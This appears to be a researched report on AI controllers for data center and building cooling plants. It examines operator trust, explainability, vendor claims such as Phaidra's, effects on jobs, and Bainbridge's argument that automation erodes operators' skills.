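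Outages are expensive enough to make this a serious concern. Donnellan and colleagues asked 77 respondents who had experienced at least a significant outage how much the worst one cost. For 71% of them it cost $100,000 or more, and for 19% it cost over $1 million. Of the respondents who had been through an outage, 89% thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. After an overheating incident, people would have an obvious reason to blame a decision to let AI run the plant.

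Managers of ordinary buildings are in a similar position. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes that they are legally responsible for safety and comfort and must explain failures to tenants or regulators. It argues that operators will disable a system they distrust, however well it did in tests. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024), which draws on a workshop of researchers, suppliers and officials, similarly concludes that a few complaints from occupants or one frustrated operator can end a project, no matter how much energy it could save.

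This explanation fits the earlier finding that most building operators in California did not regularly see energy bills. But none of these sources tested whether operators accept AI more readily when they share in the savings or when their employer formally takes responsibility for failures. A data center company could try formally taking responsibility at little cost.

### Reasons that are hard to see

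BCOOLER set a chiller 2°F above the limit to make up for a miscalibrated sensor. An operator who saw only the setpoint could reasonably have thought it was a mistake.

*Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems* (2024) argues that operators often distrust algorithms they don't understand. They don't usually develop the algorithms in their buildings, so they choose rule-based control because it seems safer. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, adds that operators need to understand, override and audit automated decisions, and that opaque numerical controllers don't give them the transparency to do so. Both papers discuss using language models in building control, partly as a remedy for this problem, so they have some reason to emphasize it.

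*Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) reviews similar evidence on advanced process control in drug factories. Operators used to controllers that each hold one quantity steady can find the software's actions counterintuitive, and some switch it off when they don't understand what it is doing. They are more likely to follow a recommendation when they can see how the software arrived at it.

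An explanation can also reduce trust. In one case from the same review, operators could compare a model's predictions with the actual condition of batteries. They often found that the two did not match and trusted the model less, which was a good outcome if the model was wrong.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which one group of participants received explanations of a software agent's behavior and another did not. The group that received explanations trusted the agent more (p ≈ 0.034) and reported a much lower mental load (p ≈ 0.0001), but was not significantly faster at the task. The participants were not running a plant, and the result for trust is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05.

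Operators sometimes copy what the software does and then run the plant without it. Henze and colleagues describe a test at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where a predictive controller cut the energy used by an office building's rooftop cooling units by about 40% over 31 days. The laboratory's facilities engineers then imitated the controller with simple rules that they could read and change themselves, and kept much of the saving. This is a sensible compromise for a small system, but it would probably be harder to do in a chiller plant with a dozen interacting settings.

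### The water-pipe experiment

In *Building trust*, an Uptime article, Weinschenk (2024) recommends choosing AI tools that display their estimated accuracy. The article cites an Australian experiment in which people reportedly had to deal with a burst water pipe, and says that displaying the odds kept their trust from falling even when their mental load increased. The experiment appears to be the one in *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* (Zhou, Arshad and colleagues, 2017), but that paper describes a different task and nearly the opposite result.

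In the experiment, 33 researchers and nine administrative staff planned budgets for inspecting water pipes. In each task, they saw curves for two prediction models, showing the share of failures each model would find for a given length of pipe inspected. A software assistant then recommended a budget. Participants could accept it or enter their own, and they rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 9.

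Some curves were plain lines, while others had bands showing uncertainty. The two models' bands either overlapped or stayed apart. To vary mental load, the researchers asked participants to remember a three-, five-, seven- or nine-digit number during the task. Each person completed 36 tasks, three for every combination of display and load.

Displaying uncertainty did not protect trust in the recommendation when people had a heavy memory load. People remembering nine digits trusted it less when they saw separate uncertainty bands than when they saw plain lines. When the bands overlapped, people trusted it less while remembering nine digits than while remembering three.

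Zhou and colleagues also conclude that displaying uncertainty raises trust when the load is light, but their evidence for this is weaker. The significant difference they report at the lightest load is between overlapping and separate bands, not between bands and plain lines. In *Effects of Personality Traits on User Trust in Human-Machine Collaborations*, Zhou, Luo and Chen analyze what is probably the same experiment and find no statistically significant evidence that the effect of displaying uncertainty depends on the load.

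This experiment was very different from running a cooling plant. No plant operators took part, and the reward was ten Australian dollars, five dollars or a chocolate bar, depending on performance. But it is still a reason to test a display under pressure before relying on it. An operator who likes seeing a range of predicted temperatures when the plant is quiet may find it distracting when several alarms go off at once.

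Other experiments differ on whether mental load raises or lowers trust. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people under a heavier load trusted a robot more and intervened less often. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) cites an earlier study in which people under a heavy load kept relying on an automated system even though they trusted it less. Busy operators might likewise leave an AI controller on because they lack the time to do its work themselves, so a low number of overrides does not prove that they trust it.

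### Standing and job security

Google's software found better settings than its engineers had, which could be unwelcome to people whose standing depends on knowing the plant. Weinschenk suggests that senior employees may see AI tools as a threat to their status as experts, and that some staff treat the software as an outsider to the team. Weinschenk recommends training, and demonstrations by respected team leaders rather than by the supplier.

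This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The article relies on general workplace research and has no interviews or survey results from data center staff on this point. Fear of losing a job is probably a smaller factor than in other industries, as Weinschenk acknowledges. In 2026, 53% of respondents to Uptime's main survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% the year before. When the 2025 survey asked about the benefits of AI, only 22% chose reduced staff levels.

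It can also be hard to tell whether an experienced operator who rejects a setting is defending their status or has a good reason, such as a valve they know sticks. A supplier who assumes the operator is defending their status could miss a real fault.

### Few public results

Companies have published little about how AI controllers have performed. STT GDC, for example, has not disclosed the result of its Phaidra pilot. According to Donnellan and colleagues, the few organizations with experience are reluctant to share their results because they fear giving away a competitive advantage. This reluctance slows adoption by everyone else.

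Accounts of failures would be especially useful. *Trust In Smart Buildings Evolution* (2026), a trade article, argues that trust in automated buildings depends on people in the industry sharing their failures in the field and reviewing each other's projects, rather than relying on suppliers' claims.

Many buyers have also heard similar promises before. At the workshop that Henze and colleagues describe, Vince Cushing, who runs a company that sells building control software, said that earlier suppliers had "poisoned the well" by promising to optimize buildings and not delivering. Henze and colleagues suggest that suppliers avoid the words "optimization" and "artificial intelligence". They also report that Siemens ended its work on predictive control for commercial buildings around 2016 and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. A building owner who knew this could reasonably wonder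 how long a supplier would support a new product.

Henze and colleagues reviewed 56 field tests and concluded that the benefits of advanced control are fairly well understood, but its costs are hardly understood. One project they cite needed ten person-months of engineering to control two floors of an office building. An operator may believe the published savings and still expect the installation to be a lot of trouble.

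### The case for caution

Uptime Institute says the decline in trust may be "a healthy degree of skepticism" from an industry that suppliers have misled before. It notes that digital twins, the Internet of Things and augmented reality were each supposed to transform data center management but had only modest results. Brown told FOSS Force that one or two mistakes by a system controlling critical equipment could be a big problem in a data center that has to get everything right.

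The answers to the list of tasks partly support this view. People were most willing to let AI analyze alarms, where a person can check the result, and least willing to let it change equipment configurations, for which Smolaks knew of no existing product. Respondents who simply disliked AI would not have distinguished so sharply between tasks. Staffing is an exception, since only 24% would let AI arrange shifts, even though a bad schedule is easy to correct and does no direct harm to the plant.

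The strongest evidence against so much caution is Vigilent's safety record, if it is accurate. The company told Uptime that its product has never caused an outage, and credits safeguards that turn on full cooling if the AI goes wrong. Siemens counts more than 1,000 Vigilent deployments. If they have run for at least 1,000 years combined without causing an outage, the formula used earlier for quiet months gives an outage rate below about 0.3% per site per year, with 95% confidence.

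If a failure cost $1 million, a 0.3% risk of one would cost an average of $3,000 a year, far less than the $140,000 saving in the example. Even a 4% saving, worth $35,000, would easily justify that risk.

But this is the supplier's own account, and the cause of an outage can be hard to establish. The record also comes mostly from air handlers, which have a simple safe state with every fan running. A chiller plant takes longer to reach full cooling, and a liquid-cooled rack leaves less time to do it. Vigilent's record is therefore a good reason to trust similar software with air handlers, but a weaker reason to trust a new controller with a chiller plant or CDUs.

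### Does trust follow use?

Suppliers argue that operators come to trust the software by working with it. Robots & Pencils, an AI consultancy that writes about electric utilities, thinks companies put too much effort into persuading and training skeptical operators. It recommends starting with narrow decisions, where operators can check and challenge the results, and giving the software more to do as its record improves. Smolaks similarly says that advisory mode saves less energy than direct control but can build confidence in the software's decisions.

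Merck approved closed-loop control immediately after a month in advisory mode, and a manager at Evoque said that skeptical staff there changed their minds once they saw results. Phaidra also publishes praise from customers, including a regional operations director in Ashburn, Virginia, who calls the product an excellent resource for new and experienced operators but particularly admires its charts of plant data. People can like the charts without trusting the controller, and similarly, the federal staff who wanted to keep Prescriptive Data's dashboard may not all have wanted its automatic control.

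Operators can also lose trust through use, as seems to have happened at the Las Vegas courthouse, where staff asked GSA to disable a later version of that software. Weinschenk describes trust as a cycle in which a person hands over a decision, sees a good result and perceives less risk the next time. After a bad result, the person would presumably perceive more risk. Satisfied customers are the ones who keep the software and appear in a supplier's publicity, so their statements can't show how often using it goes well.

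Uptime could learn more by separating the answers of people who have worked with an AI controller from those of people who haven't. If the first group were more willing to let AI choose setpoints, that would lend some support to the suppliers' argument, though companies that already trusted AI are probably more likely to have tried it. Surveying the same operators before a controller is installed and again a year later, including those whose company has switched it off, would be more informative.

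## What the operators' job became

Before AI control, chiller plant operators already spent much of their shifts monitoring equipment. Phaidra describes how rotating teams at Merck's West Point campus watched the BMS screens, adjusted setpoints, started and stopped machines by hand, and did repairs. The sequence of operations made many of these choices automatically, but operators often changed its settings because they knew the plant. ORNL's *Utilities teams keep eyes on steam lines day and night* describes similar work on steam lines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where Nathan Chancey spent a night shift among 28 monitors, looking for irregularities and listening for alarms.

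Closed-loop control changes some of the operators' tasks far more than others:

| Task | Before closed-loop control | Under closed-loop control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing setpoints | Rules choose, operators adjust | Software chooses within limits |
| Starting and stopping equipment | Rules or operators | Software in some plants, rules in others |
| Setting limits | Alarm thresholds and unwritten habits | A written list that people have to keep up to date |
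| Checking sensors | Often only after something goes wrong | Routinely, because a bad reading can mislead the software |
| Maintenance | Operators and contractors | The same people, perhaps with more time |
| Taking the plant back | Operators override a rule or a machine | Operators can also switch off the AI controller |

The biggest change for operators is that software now chooses the setpoints. BCOOLER chose 12 settings every five minutes, or 1,728 in a 12-hour shift. An operator can't review that many decisions and has to judge the software by its results, such as water temperatures and alarms.

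Limits and sensors need more work than before. In Phaidra's fictional diary from 2024, an operator discovers that some sensors are out of calibration and that the site has never measured each chiller's power separately. The operator later imagines colleagues managing the software and deciding when to change its rules. The diary shows what Phaidra would like the job to become, but real operators may not get the more interesting work. At Google, operators defined constraints for the software, while at BCOOLER's test sites much of that work fell to facility managers and engineers.

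Phaidra also tells drug manufacturers that its software will free operators to do more maintenance. This is plausible, since operators who adjust fewer setpoints have more time for other work, but the company gives no figure for the hours saved. It says Merck's operators have seen the benefits of "AI virtual teammates" but quotes none of them. Dan Fuenffinger, the operator Google quoted in 2018, praised the software's results but did not describe how his shifts had changed.

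### Jobs cut, moved or left unfilled

It is harder to tell whether AI control has eliminated operators' jobs. Phaidra's account of Merck includes no staffing figures. Across the industry, hiring is growing. Uptime Institute (2025) found that 34% of respondents to its staffing survey had increased the number of new hires that year, and that spending on salaries had risen at 55% of organizations and fallen at 8%. But data center companies are building so much that a site with AI control could have cut staff without visibly affecting these figures.

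Uptime Institute's *AI will have a limited role in data centers* (2023) reports that a quarter of respondents thought AI would reduce their operations staff within five years, and nearly half thought it would take longer. Fewer see smaller teams as a benefit of AI. Donnellan and colleagues report that the share who did in Uptime's main survey was 22% in 2025 and 18% in 2026, a difference within the margin of error of 4.4 points.

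Phaidra's advertising suggests one way operators could lose their jobs. Phaidra tells district energy companies, which heat and cool many buildings from central plants, that its software can centralize command over many assets. Staffing one control-room post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. If a company replaces such posts at four plants with one post in a single control room, it needs about 4 people instead of 17.

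Cutting staff could save an employer more than AI control saves on electricity. If each person costs $100,000 a year, removing one round-the-clock post would save $420,000 a year, compared with the $210,000–$315,000 in electricity that a 10 MW data center might save with AI control. But physical work, such as taking a chiller offline for cleaning, still requires humans, Gao said in an October 2025 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Phaidra raises $50M+ Series B to build AI agents* (2025). Gao added that robots might eventually do some of it.

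Where employers struggle to hire, AI's effect on jobs may appear as unfilled posts, which are hard to distinguish from an ordinary staff shortage. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) suggests that AI could simplify some roles and so help companies fill entry-level jobs faster. Similarly, an Uptime analyst said in Data Center Frontier's *Data Centers 'Struggle to Overcome' Ongoing Staff, Skills Shortages* (2023) that automation might be helping with hiring. However, people hired into simpler jobs may know less about the plant.

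Some jobs may move to contractors. In March 2026 Phaidra partnered with Salute, a services company with more than 2,200 employees that helps run data centers. Salute (2026) says the partners will combine Phaidra's closed-loop control with Salute's service for operating liquid-cooled servers. Salmon (2026) points out in *Salute & Phaidra unite to boost AI data centre cooling* that liquid cooling changes daily procedures and requires more monitoring and faster responses. The partnership provides staff along with the automation, but they work for Salute rather than the data center company.

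### Prism, an assistant without control

Phaidra now also sells software that does not change the plant's settings. Prism, launched in March 2026, is an assistant for data center operators and technicians (Phaidra, 2026). They ask questions in ordinary language, and a large language model helps them search the site's data for the cause of a problem.

Phaidra says Prism collects live readings and design documents, converts them to a common format and builds a *knowledge graph*, a map of how the site's equipment is connected. It then checks the incoming data for unusual behavior and shows operators the problems that matter most. For example, if a pump fails, low-flow, temperature and chiller alarms might all go off within minutes. The graph would show that all three readings depend on the same pump, so an operator could start there. Prism also writes summaries at the end of each shift.

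A language model can have trouble interpreting this kind of data. *Semantic Blindness*, a conference talk by two Phaidra employees (Singh and Levstik, 2026), says in its subtitle that 500,000 sensors confused a language model.

In Phaidra's main example, Prism detected a chiller's declining performance, and the operators investigated and found more than 50 malfunctioning fans. Phaidra puts the potential energy savings at over $2,000 a day, which at 10 cents per kWh would be about 830 kW, or up to 17 kW per fan. Much of that would probably come from the chillers, which work harder when they can't get rid of heat. The company also reports a 25% reduction in "chiller plant inefficiency" but doesn't define the term. If it means the gap between actual and best possible energy use, a plant that uses 0.80 kW/ton and could at best use 0.60 would drop to 0.75, a saving of only 6%.

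The example shows why a plant with closed-loop control might also need an assistant. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to compensate for. BCOOLER compensated for a miscalibrated chiller sensor in this way. It saved energy, but when a controller works around a fault, nobody has a reason to repair it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes, which Prism could do for a controller.

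### A retreat from autonomy?

Phaidra promised an "AI autopilot for your facility" with "No oversight required" in *Prepare your DE Systems for AI Integration* (February 2023). By October 2026 the company was deploying Prism at all of Aligned's data centers. Prism can't change any settings. Michael Welch, Aligned's chief technology officer, told Salivio that such systems "don't replace our teams' expertise - they amplify it." Aligned also plans to use Prism when bringing new capacity into service and checking the quality of the work.

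Although the wording has changed, Phaidra has not given up closed-loop control. It is extending its liquid-cooling controller across CoreWeave's data centers, and it now lists separate controllers for starting chillers and for adjusting a site's power use to suit the electricity grid. InfraPartners, which builds data centers for AI, is integrating both the Prism assistant and the liquid-cooling controller into one of its designs, according to Mann Publications' *Agents of Tech*. Phaidra has therefore added Prism to its range, though some customers may buy only the assistant. Other companies also still advertise autonomy, including Switch (2026), a data center company that says its new system turns AI data centers from "human-managed infrastructure" into an automated system.

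Vendors have a commercial reason to offer both an assistant and closed-loop control. Respondents to Uptime's surveys were far more willing to let AI analyze alarms than to let it control equipment. An assistant also doesn't need permission to write setpoints, which is often hard to get. Installing one involves connecting and cleaning the site's data, which is part of the preparation for closed-loop control if the customer wants it later.

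Merck's operators could take back control of their plants at any time, and in the months after the controllers were ready in April 2022, the plants spent an average of 16% of the time outside AI control. The 2023 slogan was therefore never a good description of how the software worked. TBPN Digest similarly describes Phaidra's controllers as permanent staff who never go offline.

### The argument about lost skill

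Uptime Institute calls skill decay an often-overlooked risk of using AI in data centers. Bainbridge had set out the reasoning for industrial automation in general, and it applies to an AI-controlled plant as follows:

1. People get worse at running a plant when they don't practice.
2. Closed-loop control takes away most of their practice.
3. Watching the software does not replace it.
4. The software tends to hand the plant back when conditions are difficult.
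5. Operators therefore have to take over when they need the most skill and have the least.

Bainbridge supports the claim about practice with studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators make few changes and the process settles quickly, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may become inexperienced again and struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. Knowledge fades too, since people more easily recall what they use often.

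In a cooling plant, operators' loss of knowledge probably matters more than their loss of manual skill. Local controllers still open the valves and regulate the chillers after the AI controller switches off, so operators rarely have to control a temperature by hand. But someone still has to diagnose problems, such as why the water is getting warmer when every pump appears to be running.

How much practice operators still get depends on how reliable the software is. At Merck, each plant spent about 27 hours a week outside AI control. Shared equally among four crews, as at Oak Ridge, that would be almost 7 hours per crew. If the software ran 99% of the time, each crew would get 25 minutes a week. Even during those hours, crews would leave many of the decisions to the sequence of operations. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training,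 because people rarely have to intervene.

Watching is a poor substitute because, according to research Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also expects operators to judge whether the software's choices are good, even though it installed the software because the software makes better choices than they do.

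The claim that software hands back control at bad moments is more convincing for unplanned exits than for exits in general, many of which are for planned maintenance. Suppose difficult conditions, such as a heat wave or a failing machine, make up 5% of the year, and the software makes an unplanned exit once in every 1,000 ordinary hours and once in every 50 difficult ones. It would then exit about eight times a year in ordinary conditions and nine times in difficult ones, so more than half of the unplanned exits would happen in 5% of the hours.

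An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled processes by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the earlier example of a chilled-water loop, the water reached its limit just over three minutes after the chillers stopped, when an operator who hadn't been following the plant would still be finding out what had happened.

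Bainbridge does not estimate how quickly skill fades, and the examples come from process plants and aircraft, so the argument applies to cooling plants only by analogy. A data center company could measure the effect by timing its operators as they diagnose simulated faults, before it installs an AI controller and again a year later. It would also need to test a similar group at a plant without AI control, because people may improve simply by repeating the test.

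### How well the replies hold up

The older rules already ran many plants automatically, so operators may lose less practice to AI control than the argument implies. Chancey's 28 monitors suggest that a utility operator already spent much of the shift watching. But automation was never universal. *Chiller-Plant Control*, from a Trane training manual, says that some chiller plants never got beyond manual control and that others went back to it shortly after the building opened. Operators feared that a control error would damage expensive machines. Operators at Merck also intervened often. The loss of practice is therefore likely to be greater at plants whose staff adjusted the settings every day than at those whose staff seldom touched them.

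The rules also make the handover easier, since they take over when the AI controller disengages. But they need maintenance too. Merck used to reprogram its sequence of operations every few years as equipment wore out and production changed, which was expensive. An owner whose AI controller runs the plant nearly all the time has less reason to pay for this. After ten years, the plant could have changed a lot while the backup rules stayed the same, and the operators would have to correct for the outdated rules.

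Google's staff learned from the software that it was worth spreading the load over more machines, but they did so while reading its recommendations and entering them by hand. Under closed-loop control, operators see the results without having to think about each setting, so they would probably learn less unless someone regularly went through the software's decisions with them.

Retirement may threaten operators' skill more than automation does. A *Network World* report reposted on longform.social quotes Rose Weinschenk of Uptime on a "silver tsunami" of retirements and on employers who would rather poach staff than train them. About 25% of staff were leaving for competitors. In Uptime's 2025 staffing survey, 57% of respondents named junior and mid-level operations staff among the roles with the highest turnover. If experienced operators are leaving, a company will lose much of their knowledge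 even without AI control.

Phaidra argues that its software preserves some of what senior staff know because it learns from records of how they ran the plant. But the records often don't include why staff acted as they did, so the software can't distinguish a useful precaution from an old habit.

Bainbridge's argument also becomes stronger as operators retire. She warned in 1983 that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The first operators to supervise an AI controller can remember how the plant behaves without it. Their replacements may never have run the plant without one, so they would lack the skill and have little chance to learn it.

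An assistant such as Prism could help these newcomers by explaining things they would otherwise have to ask a senior colleague. It could also take away their remaining practice, because with both products the software would choose the settings and do much of the diagnosis. Bainbridge points out that people who follow a computer's advice respond more slowly than those who work out what to do themselves, and get no practice in thinking. People also remember information better when they have had to work with it, so a display that makes everything obvious may teach them less. An operator who spends a day tracing a fault through the drawings learns how the plant fits together.

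### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. This would be fairly cheap in a cooling plant. If an AI controller saves 160 kW and operators switch it off for one hour in each 12-hour shift, the plant uses about 117,000 kWh more a year. At 10 cents per kWh, that costs $11,700 out of a yearly saving of about $140,000. Chillers should not start and stop too often, so one longer session a week might work better than a daily hour. Crews would also have to take turns so that the night shift gets practice too.

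Practice may also improve morale. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. Bainbridge links this to the value people place on their skill, and calls a job of only monitoring very boring but very responsible. But automation doesn't have to make the work worse. In a 1979 study that Bainbridge cites, operators tended to have less stress and better health when the process was well controlled, whether by people or by adequate automatic systems. Those with more varied activities tended to feel a greater sense of achievement.

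Simulators let operators practice for events that are too dangerous or rare to rehearse on a working plant. A simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but training operators to react quickly requires an accurate one. Phaidra and NVIDIA built a detailed simulation to train the liquid-cooling controller, and a similar one could train people. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

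When cooling fails in liquid-cooled racks, even a well-trained operator would be too slow to respond. Bainbridge argues that when a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, however expensive that is. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. A data center company that puts an AI controller on its coolant distribution units therefore needs a dependable automatic backup. Its operators should practice the work that follows once the backup has taken over, such as finding the cause and deciding when to turn the controller back on.
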